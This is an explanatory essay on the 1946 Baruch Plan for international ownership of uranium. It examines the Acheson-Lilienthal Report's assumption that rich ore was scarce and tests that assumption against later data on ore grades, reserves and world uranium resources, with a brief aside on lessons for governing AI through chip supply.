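# The uranium scarcity assumption behind international control of raw materials in 1946

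## The 1946 plan to put uranium under international ownership

In June 1946, ten months after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international agency take control of the world's uranium and thorium. Atomic bombs and atomic power both depend on these metals. The agency would also have run every plant that could make the explosive material for a bomb. United Nations delegates debated the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, until 1949 but never agreed on it.

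The plan depended partly on the scarcity assumption, the belief that usable ore lay in few enough places for one agency to control it. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. Interest in the episode has revived among people who work on artificial intelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied it for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and some proposals for governing AI now rely on there being few firms that make advanced chips, much as the 1946 plan relied on there being few rich mines.

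### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. When a neutron (one of the particles that make up nuclei) splits a nucleus, the fission releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission sets off at least one more, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. Several kinds of heavy nucleus will split under bombardment, but very few can support a chain reaction. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the study behind the American plan, that uranium is the only natural substance that can.

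Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb as mined. It is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight. About 0.7 percent is uranium 235, the isotope that splits readily enough for an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium 238. Bomb makers can produce usable material in two ways, both of which start with mined uranium. They can concentrate the uranium 235, a process called enrichment, or they can load natural uranium into a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate. In the reactor, some of the uranium 238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, an element that barely exists in nature and works in a bomb as uranium 235 does.

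Thorium is slightly more abundant than uranium, but it cannot start a chain reaction. In a reactor that already runs on uranium or plutonium, neutrons convert some of the thorium into uranium 233, a third possible bomb material after uranium 235 and plutonium. In 1946 all three were called "fissionable material", meaning material that a bomb or reactor can use. A country with thorium but no uranium therefore cannot start a chain reaction, while a country with a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to stretch its supply. Barnard and colleagues concluded that absolute control of uranium would be a sufficient safeguard where raw materials were concerned, but they wanted thorium controlled as well in case some uranium escaped the system.

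Making a nuclear weapon starts with ore, rock that contains enough of a metal to be worth mining. The ore's grade is the metal's share of the rock's weight. Miners dig the ore, and a refinery turns it into uranium metal or a uranium salt. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, used both methods of producing fissionable material from uranium. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes an industrial complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium by three methods in parallel, and another at Hanford, Washington, where large reactors made plutonium and chemical plants extracted it. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs that used these materials.

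These processes used a great deal of uranium for each bomb. By the figures in Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb took 8,300 kilograms of natural uranium to produce. The 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb took about 24,000. The amount of rock needed depends on the ore grade. Summerscales puts typical ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, the richest in the world, at 65 percent uranium. The uranium for a plutonium bomb would take some 40 tonnes of rock at about that grade and 24,000 tonnes at 0.1 percent, even if the refinery lost nothing.

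The physics behind the plan has held up rather well. Barnard and colleagues misjudged fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, which they thought people might never reproduce on earth. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, but hydrogen bombs still required uranium because it takes a fission explosion to set one off. The UN Atomic Energy Commission named uranium and thorium as the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). American advisers who reexamined the question around 1950, in a paper that the Department of State later published, knew of no discovery pointing to any other.

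### The Board of Consultants and the Atomic Development Authority

On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets' one condition was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, without a dissenting vote.

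At that point the American government had promised to seek international control but had not worked out what it would look like. On 7 January the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to study the matter. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime science, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee decided it first needed somebody to review all the facts full-time, so on 23 January it appointed a five-man Board of Consultants.

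David Lilienthal, who chaired the Board, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that owned dams and power stations. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The other three came from industry: Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was technical director of the Monsanto Chemical Company, and Harry Winne ran engineering policy at General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and Summerscales calls him the report's primary author. None of the five was a geologist, though they consulted geologists. They worked for a little over seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and dated their report 16 March 1946. Its formal title is *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, but most people call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Board offered it as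 "a place to begin" rather than a finished plan.

The Board began by looking for a way to make inspection work. Most people then had in mind a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. A nation could lawfully mine uranium, run reactors and accumulate plutonium, and the world would have little except that nation's good faith to rely on that it would not build bombs. The Board unanimously decided that inspection alone would not be enough and that nations would have to give up control of the dangerous activities altogether.

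The 1946 plan counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a weapon: getting the raw materials, producing fissionable material, or turning that material into a bomb. It therefore classed mining as dangerous, even though a country with only a uranium mine is far from having a bomb.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving all of these activities to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would have owned or leased uranium and thorium deposits wherever the metals occurred in useful quantities. Its geologists would have kept surveying the world for new deposits, with a right of access to any region. It would have done all the mining and refining, held the stockpiles, and sold by-products such as radium and vanadium. It would also have owned the enrichment plants and the large reactors, including those at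 Oak Ridge and Hanford. Even research on atomic explosives would have been reserved for the Authority, on the argument that an agency that fell behind in the science would not recognise new dangers.

Nations and private firms would have kept the rest of the field, including medical and scientific work with radioactive materials, small research reactors and some power stations. The Authority would have licensed these activities and leased the fuel for them. The Board expected that about half of any large atomic power industry would still be in international hands, because the dangerous plants that made fuel for the "safe" reactors would have to generate roughly as much power as those reactors did.

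The safe half relied on "denaturing", or treating fissionable material so that it still worked in a reactor but not in a bomb, unless someone reversed the treatment, which would be difficult. Zaidi and Dafoe write that this is not technically possible. That seems too sweeping for uranium, since mixing uranium 235 back into uranium 238 makes it unusable in bombs until someone enriches it again. But the Board was wrong to hope that denaturing would work for plutonium. The safe activities were therefore less safe than the Board supposed, which made control of the ore and the big plants more important.

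The Authority would have taken over raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives. The Board did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, and left the date to a later political decision. At the end of the process, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, no nation would have legally owned atomic weapons, stocks of raw or fissionable material, or the plants that made them. The Board admitted that it had not settled some hard questions, such as how to compensate mine owners and which mines to work when the world did not need all their output.

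### Baruch's speech and the talks to 1949

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to represent the United States on the UN commission. The government published the Board's report later that month. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, Baruch complained that merely delivering the report would make him a "messenger boy". After some months of argument, he adopted most of the Board's scheme and added to it.

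Baruch presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but now described its power over ore as "dominion", a looser word than ownership. His largest addition in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) concerned punishment. He asked for penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working.

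Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement, and arrangements for checking compliance would come afterwards. He also rejected any limit on the veto. In July he said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

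The commission kept working anyway, and that autumn its Scientific and Technical Committee reported that it found nothing in the available scientific facts to show that effective control was technologically unfeasible. The committee had expressly excluded politics from its assessment. Most of its information came from the United States, so the Soviet member called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a first report built largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy considers the plan effectively dead from about then, much more because of distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union than because of ore.

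The formal talks went on for almost three more years. The Security Council could not agree on the first report and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. A second report followed in September, this time with the Soviet Union voting against it, and in May 1948 the commission conceded in a third report that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve all three. In November the General Assembly, where no veto applied, endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. The vote was not binding, and Wu judges that it was worth more as propaganda than as a step towards agreement.

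On 29 July 1949 the commission resolved, by nine votes to two, that further discussion would serve no useful purpose until its sponsoring powers found a basis for agreement. The resolution, printed in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949), described the differences as "irreconcilable at the Commission level". The Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, wrote in *Atomic Commission Suspends Activities* (1949) that the commission had "voted itself out of business". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August. The sponsoring powers reported in October that they were still deadlocked, and in November the General Assembly let the suspension stand.

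No such agency ever took over a mine, so nobody found out whether it could have controlled the ore. The people who designed it plainly thought it could. Baruch told the commission that tight control of raw materials was "a keystone of the plan". The Board accepted that prospectors would find new deposits, but understood from the experts that rich ones form only under special geological conditions. In a 1945 assessment that the Department of State later published, American officials had similarly thought new uranium finds quite possible in places such as China or Portuguese West Africa, but doubted that those countries had the industry to make much use of them.

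## The argument from scarce ore to international ownership

The Board of Consultants believed that a single agency could control the world's uranium, but it never set out the full argument in one place. The steps appear in several chapters of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, among proposals about reactors, staffing and research. Put in order, they come to five premises:

1. Nobody can make fissionable material in quantity without uranium, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium.
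2. Rich ore forms only under special geological conditions, so the area that an agency would have to survey and control is limited.
3. Poor ore can wait until the Atomic Development Authority learns how to use it.
4. The Authority will know about new deposits before anyone else does.
5. Any mine that someone else runs is unlawful, and other people will be able to see it.

If all five premises are true, one agency can control the raw material for atomic bombs. The Board stated most of this argument fairly directly, but the premise about poor ore is partly an inference from the tasks the Board gave the Authority.

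Controlling raw materials looked like a small enough job to attempt because physics narrowed it to two metals and geology narrowed it to limited areas of land. The other premises are reasons to think the job would stay small as prospectors found more ore and engineers learned to use lower-grade ore.

### Uranium as the indispensable material

The Board introduced the subject by supposing that atomic energy might soon be obtained from "clay or iron or some other common material", which would make preventing misuse vastly more difficult. Some people took this possibility seriously at the time. The Board mentioned a statement, attributed to a high official, that scientists would soon be able to extract atomic energy from materials such as clay.

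The Board concluded from nuclear physics that uranium is the only substance occurring naturally in any abundance that can sustain a chain reaction. Only the lightest and heaviest nuclei can release energy on a large scale, which rules out iron and the main metals in clay. The heaviest nuclei split easily because they carry so much electric charge. Physicists already knew of perhaps a dozen kinds that would split, and the Board expected the list to grow, but it did not expect further discoveries to change this conclusion. It also considered the popular idea that any matter can turn into energy. By its figures, a kilogram of anything would yield as much energy as the United States consumed in power over three months, but the Board thought the prospect too remote to matter in designing a system of control.

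Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who traces the plan's focus on uranium to Oppenheimer's belief that international control could not rest on secrecy. Foreign scientists would work out the physics sooner or later, but they could not make a bomb without uranium.

The plan included thorium as a safeguard in case some uranium escaped control. The Board noted that the two metals sometimes occur in the same deposits, which would make it convenient to control both. It was slightly more lenient about thorium. Any national attempt to mine uranium would have been illegal, whereas for thorium the illegal act the Board specified was stockpiling.

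Fusion is the obvious challenge to the claim that uranium is indispensable. The Board doubted that anyone could reproduce on earth the heat and gravity that sustain fusion in the sun, yet the United States tested a hydrogen bomb less than seven years later. If fusion had offered a separate route to a bomb, controlling uranium would have been much less useful, because no agency could have controlled hydrogen, which is present in all water.

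Fusion did not offer a way around uranium, because fusion fuel needs something to ignite it. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes from the advice that a committee under Oppenheimer gave the American government after the first Soviet atomic test. The committee referred to "the problem of initiation", meaning how to start the fusion reaction. Weapon designers solved it by exploding a fission bomb beside the fusion fuel to heat and compress it. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb still had to obtain uranium, so the premise held, although the Board's forecast about fusion was wrong.

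The forecast may also have been less naive than it looks. The Board was writing about a sustained fusion reaction, like the sun's, while a bomb needs only a brief one. American physicists had been working on the theory of a fusion bomb since about 1942, and Oppenheimer knew of that work. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged leaving some facts out of the published report for security reasons, so it may not contain everything they thought about fusion.

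Fusion made the diversion of uranium more dangerous. Physicists thought a hydrogen bomb might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, and a country that diverted enough uranium for one fission bomb might use it to set off a hydrogen bomb. The Authority would therefore have had to worry more about small losses than the Board probably expected.

### Scarce rich ore and plentiful uranium

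The Board believed that rich ore was scarce, but not uranium itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that uranium and thorium "are distributed with relative abundance throughout the world", and that people would clearly discover many sources beyond the known ones. But high concentrations, as the Board understood the experts, occur "only under very special geologic conditions", so the areas that an agency would need to survey, enter and eventually control seemed relatively limited. Descriptions of the plan often imply that its designers thought uranium itself was rare. Summerscales, for example, writes that uranium ore "was thought to be a rare and therefore potentially controllable resource".

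Other passages support this reading. Barnard and colleagues quoted at length from a study of the prospects for atomic power by four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. The physicists had considered reactors that would supply heat and power on the scale of world consumption, and saw no significant limit in the availability or cost of the basic materials. The Board would hardly have relied on that study if it had thought uranium scarce. It also expected the Authority to have more mines than it needed, at least for a while. Lilienthal took a similar view two years later, when he chaired the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission. He told reporters that the world had enough uranium for "the indefinite future", though he did not expect an unlimited supply, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Uranium Supplies Assured for the Indefinite Future* (1948).

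The confusion is understandable, because one member of the Board later stated the point less precisely. In *Atomic Energy Control*, Barnard (1948) told students at Dartmouth College that the "relative scarcity" of uranium and thorium, and their unequal distribution around the world, had already created a deadly international competition. He did not mention that only rich ore was scarce, though he qualified the claim with "so far as anyone knows".

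The Board already expected people to find thinly spread uranium in many more countries, so such finds would not have proved it wrong. Its argument would have been seriously weakened if prospectors had found rich ore in many new places, or if engineers had made poor ore usable at a price governments would pay.

The Board was also much less sure of its geology than of its physics. It repeatedly wrote "we know" when discussing physics, but it described its claim about ore as "apparently the view of the authorities" and its conclusion about limited areas as what this "would seem to mean". The passage contains no ore grades, tonnages or names of deposits, possibly because of secrecy. A reader in 1946 could not tell how rich an ore had to be to count as a high concentration, and the number of rich deposits in the world depends a great deal on that threshold.

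The "relatively few places" with large uranium supplies numbered six in one contemporary account. *Uranium Supplies*, a New Zealand newspaper report from September 1946, describes a speech in London by the physicist Mark Oliphant, who considered control of raw materials the most hopeful approach to the whole problem. He said that Belgium, which then ruled the Congo, had the largest supplies, and that Canada, Brazil, India, the Dutch East Indies and Australia also had large ones. A single agency might manage six such territories, but it would have to negotiate over all of them. Oliphant thought the United States had "precious little" uranium of its own, and was not surprised that other nations were suspicious when it proposed to put everybody's ore under control.

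### Why uranium seemed easier to control than iron or oil

The Board compared uranium with clay and iron, which are available almost everywhere, and with oil, which many countries have but many others lack. It wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that rich sources of uranium and thorium occur in relatively few places "as compared, for example, with oil".

The Board used this comparison mainly to explain why nations would fight over uranium. It expected a worse rivalry than the one over oil because rich sources were few and a great deal of military power was at stake. Barnard still held this view in 1948, when he ranked petroleum as probably the next most active source of competition after uranium. In the Board's argument, scarcity made national ownership of mines dangerous, because each country would fear that its rivals were getting the few good deposits. It also made international ownership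 practical, because an agency could take over a few deposits more easily than many.

If rich ore had turned out to be common, nations would have had less reason to compete for it, but an international agency would have had more trouble controlling it. Control would still have been needed, because a country with its own ore could build bombs without competing with anyone.

In 1946, uranium was also more practical to control internationally than oil or iron because industry hardly used it. The Board observed that uranium and thorium had only "restricted commercial significance". An agency that took over iron ore would have had to run much of the world's heavy industry, while the Authority could supply existing buyers of uranium and thorium without much difficulty.

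But the small market also weakened the evidence that rich deposits were rare. Before the war, mining companies had valued uranium ore mostly for its radium or vanadium, and few people had reason to look for uranium or record poorer deposits. Geologists in 1946 knew about the places where somebody had happened to find rich ore but much less about places where nobody had looked. Prospectors with better reasons to search soon found a good deal more.

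### Poor ore and the next decade or two

The Board proposed that the Authority control only deposits that held "useful quantities" of uranium. It also wanted the Authority to look constantly for ways to recover the metals from materials that contained very little of them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists both as duties of the Authority but does not explain how they were connected.

The connection seems to be that the Authority can safely leave alone ore that nobody knows how to use, because such ore cannot supply a bomb programme. Improved methods might make some of it usable. If the Authority discovers those methods, or at least keeps up with them, it can take control of the newly usable deposits before anyone else exploits them. The Board applied the same reasoning to materials other than uranium and thorium. If any of these might one day produce atomic energy, the Board wanted the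 Authority to be the first to know, so that it could extend its safeguards in time.

A difficulty with this reasoning is that "useful" depends on who wants the ore and how badly. A mining company will leave a deposit in the ground if the metal costs more to extract than it will sell for, and an agency with better mines elsewhere may have no use for it either. A government that wants an atomic bomb may mine the same deposit despite the cost, and it can order people to do the work. The Soviet Union, which was short of rich ore, was already turning to poor deposits.

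The Board saw little hope for any scheme that tried to solve the problem for all time. It aimed for arrangements that had a reasonable prospect of lasting "for the next decade or two" and were flexible enough to adapt as conditions changed. A fair test of its assumptions about ore would therefore cover the period up to about 1966. Discoveries made long after that might have caused trouble for the Authority, but they would not show that the Board had misjudged the period it was planning for.

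The appeal to flexibility is less convincing. Barnard and colleagues argued that if other materials became dangerous, adding them to a working system would be far easier than setting the system up had been. This is plausible for a material that, like uranium, comes from a modest number of deposits, but hard to believe for a common one. The Board itself had said that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could supply atomic energy. An experienced agency would face much the same difficulty as a new one. Similarly, if low-grade uranium ore became usable, the number of places the Authority had to control might increase enormously, even with no new material on its list.

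### New deposits and unlawful mines

The Authority would have needed to know where uranium was even in places where it did not intend to mine. Barnard explained in 1948 that an agency cannot tell whether anyone is secretly extracting uranium unless it knows where the deposits are. He called the search for deposits the Authority's first essential duty.

The Board had good reason to expect that the Authority would learn more about the geology of uranium than "any single nation could possibly" know. The Authority would have surveyed many countries, operated all the mines and employed its own researchers. It would also have had no lawful competitors in the search for uranium, because the Board classed prospecting for it as a dangerous activity that nations should give up.

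The Authority could know more than any other body about the world's uranium and still not be the first to learn of every deposit. A government might discover one on its own territory, perhaps while looking for another metal, and not report it, leaving the Authority without the information it most needed.

Much would have depended on access. The Board hoped that the known geology would make it possible to limit the surveyors' access from the start, and that they would need less as they ruled areas out, although they would keep the right to return anywhere. Elsewhere in its report it was more cautious, saying that making a geological survey reliable without making it prohibitively difficult was a major technical problem, and that access was a political problem too. The Board suggested that if the Authority was suspicious of a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body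 such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let it in. The Board offered this only as an idea worth exploring, and it depended on the government's consent.

The rule against national mining was meant to make cheating easier to detect. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the ore. Under the rule, any mine not run by the Authority would be illegal whatever its purpose, which is why the Board called such a mine a "red light" in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Board thought that this rule, together with what people knew about the world's ore deposits, reduced the problem of detection to "quite manageable proportions".

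The rule helps an inspector interpret a mine only after he has found it. The Board admitted that camouflage or a remote location could make a single illegal operation much harder to detect. But it thought that a country that wanted a threatening number of bombs would need mines, refineries and huge plants, and that an effort on this scale "should be impossible to hide". Barnard and colleagues did not reconcile this with their statement in an earlier chapter that even a vast effort might be concealed, and that suitable measures could only reduce the danger.

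Barnard's lecture suggests that he relied more on the plants than on the mines. He thought atomic bombs were the easiest weapons of mass destruction to control because making them takes large amounts of material and electric power and gives off a lot of heat and radiation. He said a small country could make biological weapons in small laboratories, with nothing comparable for inspectors to notice. The scarcity of rich ore also helps inspectors by reducing the number of places they have to search for mines. It would help less if rich ore turned up in many more regions, or if cheats could use ordinary rock.

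In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) had doubts about relying on inspection alone, even if nations gave up all uranium mining and refining. He conceded that an agency that only checked compliance might work, but he doubted that it could find people with the skill and endurance for such a dreary job. He still considered inspection against illegal mining an essential function of an international authority, so he proposed giving the authority interesting work in research and atomic power as well, to attract capable people.

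The Board accepted that some risk of illicit mining would remain under any plan, and it was willing to disregard amounts of material that were small compared with the amount needed for a weapon. A single bomb took tonnes of natural uranium, so a secret mine would have needed a substantial output to be useful. The Board asked its readers to weigh the remaining risk against the alternative, which it took to be a world in which nations armed themselves with atomic weapons and no one controlled the ore.

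## What it means for a metal to be scarce

Calling uranium scarce can mean at least four things: that the Earth's crust contains little of it, that few deposits are rich, that reserves minable at the current price are small, or that a few owners hold the supply. The Board of Consultants relied on the second meaning. Any one of the four can be true of a metal while the others are false, and uranium provides examples.

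### How much uranium the crust contains

Crustal abundance is the average concentration of an element in the Earth's crust. World Nuclear News' *CNNC launches test platform to extract uranium from seawater* gives a figure for uranium of about 2.7 parts per million by weight. A cubic metre of ordinary rock therefore contains about seven grams of uranium. The other values below are approximate, and published estimates differ somewhat.

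| Metal | Parts per million in the crust |
|---|---|
| Iron | 56,000 |
| Zinc | 70 |
| Copper | 60 |
| Lead | 14 |
| Uranium | 2.7 |
| Tin | 2.3 |
| Silver | 0.08 |
| Gold | 0.004 |

In *Supply of Uranium*, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says uranium is about as common as tin or zinc. That is right for tin, but zinc is about 25 times as common as uranium. Whether uranium counts as rare depends on which metal it is compared with. The earth's crust contains over 20 times as much copper as uranium, but over 30 times as much uranium as silver.

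A metal's average abundance is a poor guide to how much can be mined, because miners work ore, which forms where a natural process has concentrated the metal. Groundwater, for instance, can dissolve uranium from a large volume of rock and deposit it in a small one where the chemistry changes. Ore at 0.1 per cent has nearly 400 times the average concentration, and Shinkolobwe's ore, at 65 per cent, had about 240,000 times. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) counts at least 15 types of uranium deposit in *Uranium* (2025), so the "very special geologic conditions" that the Board had heard about take many forms.

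### The rock needed for 100 tonnes of uranium

The weight of rock a miner needs is the weight of metal divided by the ore grade. Take 100 tonnes of uranium, about enough for four plutonium bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and suppose the mill recovers all of it. At a grade of 50 per cent, this takes 200 tonnes of rock. At 0.2 per cent it takes 50,000 tonnes, and at 0.02 per cent 500,000. Getting it from ordinary rock would take about 37 million tonnes. In practice miners have to move more rock, because mills lose some of the metal and barren rock has to be cleared to reach the ore.

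Two hundred tonnes would fit in a few railway wagons, which helps explain why the richest deposits mattered so much to anyone who wanted a bomb quickly. Half a million tonnes would fill about 10,000 wagons, but a state could manage it. The largest open-pit copper mines today move that much rock within days.

Uranium ores vary widely in grade. The World Nuclear Association classes ore with 0.1 per cent uranium as low-grade, ore with 2 per cent as high-grade and ore with 20 per cent as very high-grade, with Canada as its example of the last. Very few deposits reach 20 per cent, although uranium is as common as tin.

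A tonnage of ore means little unless its grade is known. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia's energy minister announced the discovery of 110 million tonnes of uranium-bearing material in the Medina region, according to nuclear-news' *Saudi Arabia Discovers 110 Million Tonnes of Uranium-Bearing Ore* (2026). That material would contain 110,000 tonnes of uranium, nearly two years of world output, at a grade of 0.1 per cent, but only about 300 tonnes at the average grade of the Earth's crust.

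### Why reserves grow and shrink

Reserves are ore that somebody has located and can mine at a profit with current methods and prices. Resources are a wider category that covers all known or inferred ore that people might mine at some stated cost. The USGS compares reserves to a working inventory in its *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. Drilling costs money, so a company with enough ore for its plans has little reason to confirm more. Small reserves may therefore only show that nobody needed larger ones. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves stood at 980 million in 2024.

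A higher price turns rock that was not worth mining into ore, and the uranium boom of the 1950s began partly because governments offered to pay more. Exploration also adds new deposits. Australia had the most dramatic rise in well-established resources over the previous 11 years among the countries compared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's Bulletin in 1976.

New extraction methods can make poorer ore profitable. With in situ recovery, operators pump a solution into underground ore to dissolve the uranium, then pump the solution back up, so they don't have to dig out the ore. The USGS counted seven American uranium operations in 2024, six of which used this method. It works only in ore that liquid can flow through, but there the amount of rock per tonne of uranium matters much less. Elsewhere, miners recover uranium along with another metal. At Olympic Dam in South Australia, which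 Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026* (2026) ranks as the world's largest uranium deposit, that metal is copper, and it helps pay for the digging.

Reserves can also shrink while the metal stays in the ground. In 1981 the IAEA reported that the uranium price had dropped from about $115 a kilogram in early 1978 to about $70 while production costs rose, and that American reserves, especially the low-cost ones, had fallen drastically. Measured by reserves, uranium had become much scarcer in the United States within about three years, although the amount in the crust and the number of rich deposits were much the same.

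### World resources by cost

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the IAEA publish a count of the world's uranium, known as the Red Book, about every two years. They sort resources by the cost of recovering a kilogram of uranium. The cost classes are cumulative, so the total below $260 includes everything below $130. "Identified" resources include both ore that geologists have measured fairly well and ore they infer from surrounding evidence.

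The latest edition, published in September 2026, puts identified resources recoverable for less than $260 a kilogram at more than 8.1 million tonnes on 1 January 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). That was 2.1 per cent more than in the previous edition, NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025), which lists just over 7.9 million tonnes on 1 January 2023, including 5.9 million below $130. The Rosatom Newsletter's *Uranium*, from Russia's state nuclear company, puts about a quarter of the total, or roughly 2 million tonnes, below $80. Only four countries reported any uranium below $40, and Kazakhstan had three quarters of it.

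The world's reactors need about 64,500 tonnes of uranium a year, according to *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand* (Campbell, 2026). At that rate, the 8.1 million tonnes would last about 125 years, the uranium below $130 about 90 years and the uranium below $80 about 30. Any estimate of how many years of uranium the world has left therefore depends on an assumed price, even if it is unstated, and an assumed rate of use. World Nuclear News reports that demand could more than double by 2050. The agencies still expect identified resources to be sufficient until then, provided that companies invest in new mines.

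Total resources can grow while the supply of cheap ore shrinks. NEA and IAEA found that resources below $80 fell by 6 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and those below $40 by 14 per cent. Much of the fall came from reassessments in Brazil and Uzbekistan, but the agencies also describe a continuing trend of moving ore into higher-cost classes. The total below $130 has also declined, from 6.14 million tonnes in the 2018 edition (NEA, 2019). Inflation probably accounts for some of these declines, because it raises mining costs while the dollar limits of the classes stay fixed.

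Prices have risen as well. The long-term price reached $96.50 per pound of uranium oxide at the end of September 2026, according to Energy Metal News' *Long-Term Uranium Price Moves Past Its 2007 Peak* (2026). That is about $250 per kilogram of uranium, close to the limit of the most expensive class. A mine needs a margin above its costs, so not all 8.1 million tonnes would be profitable, but the price now covers the cost of extracting ore that nobody would have mined at $80. The head of Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, told investors in August that the era of "cheap" uranium was fading away, according to World Nuclear News' *'New realities' for Kazatomprom as demand accelerates* (2026).

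### How much more uranium lies in poorer ore

The Red Book totals cover ore that people have found or have good reason to infer. Deffeyes and MacGregor (1980) estimated in *World Uranium Resources* that recoverable uranium rises roughly 300-fold with each tenfold fall in the ore grade miners will accept.

Deffeyes and MacGregor first asked whether the crust's uranium roughly follows a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution, a plot of the amount of uranium against the logarithm of the grade forms a bell curve, with ordinary rock near the peak and rich ore in a thin tail at one end. *Uranium distribution in crust* (Tungsten, 2007), a chart drawn from their data, shows vein deposits above 10,000 parts per million, or 1 per cent. Many sandstone ores lie between 200 and 2,000, black shales between 20 and 100, and granites between 3 and 10. Deffeyes and MacGregor then asked whether the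 deposits that companies had mined looked like part of the high-grade tail. They found that a single curve could describe both sets of data, and took the 300-fold figure from its slope.

Since 300 is about 10 to the power 2.5, the amount of uranium along this stretch of the curve is roughly proportional to the grade to the power −2.5. At half the grade, there would be five or six times as much uranium. The amount of rock rises faster, about 3,000-fold for each tenfold fall in grade, because each tonne contains less metal.

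If the estimate is even roughly right, it weakens the case for controlling uranium by controlling rich ore. A miner who turns from ore at 0.2 per cent to ore at 0.02 per cent has to process ten times as much rock for each tonne of uranium, but the world has about 300 times as much uranium at the lower grade.

Deffeyes and MacGregor called this an approximate argument. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous statistical basis for expecting a log-normal distribution, and that uranium has very complex chemistry and forms many kinds of deposit. A bell curve also flattens towards its peak, so the 300-fold rise cannot continue down to ordinary rock. Mining records cover only ore that somebody thought worth mining, so the poorer part of the curve is largely inferred.

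Later tests give the log-normal assumption mixed support. Singer (2011), in *A lognormal distribution of metal resources*, examined the copper, zinc, lead, silver and gold in 1,984 well-explored deposits and found that the pooled figures fitted the curve poorly. When he added some other metals and sorted the deposits into 19 geological types, the log-normal fit failed in only eight of 73 tests. Uranium seems to behave similarly. *Global grade-and-tonnage modeling of uranium deposits* (2018) reports that the grades and tonnages of most deposit types fit log-normal curves. But Deffeyes and MacGregor needed one curve for the entire crust. Separate curves for each deposit type need not add up to a single smooth one, and there could be little uranium at grades between those of the poorest ore and ordinary rock.

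A few years earlier, Lieberman (1976) had also drawn on American mining records. *United States Uranium Resources* studied the history of discoveries and reached the gloomier conclusion that little high-grade ore remained to be found. About 98 per cent of American production at the time came from three districts. The disagreement with Deffeyes and MacGregor is smaller than it looks, because Lieberman's conclusion concerned high-grade ore in one country, while they were mostly interested in lower grades, which could remain plentiful after the rich ore ran out.

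A more general reason for caution about any such curve is that nobody can know whether undiscovered deposits exist. Patiño Douce (2015) makes this point in *Metallic Mineral Resources in the Twenty-First Century*, and estimates that demand for metals over the rest of the century may require 5 to 10 times as much as known deposits contain. He adds that statistics on the known deposits can suggest how large the undiscovered ones would have to be to meet that demand.

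The 300-fold estimate also gives only the tonnage of uranium, while the 1946 plan depended on how many places contained it. An agency might be able to control a great deal of uranium if most of it lay in a few enormous deposits. One deposit, Olympic Dam, holds 17 per cent of the world's identified resources, according to the NEA and IAEA.

### Uranium from seawater

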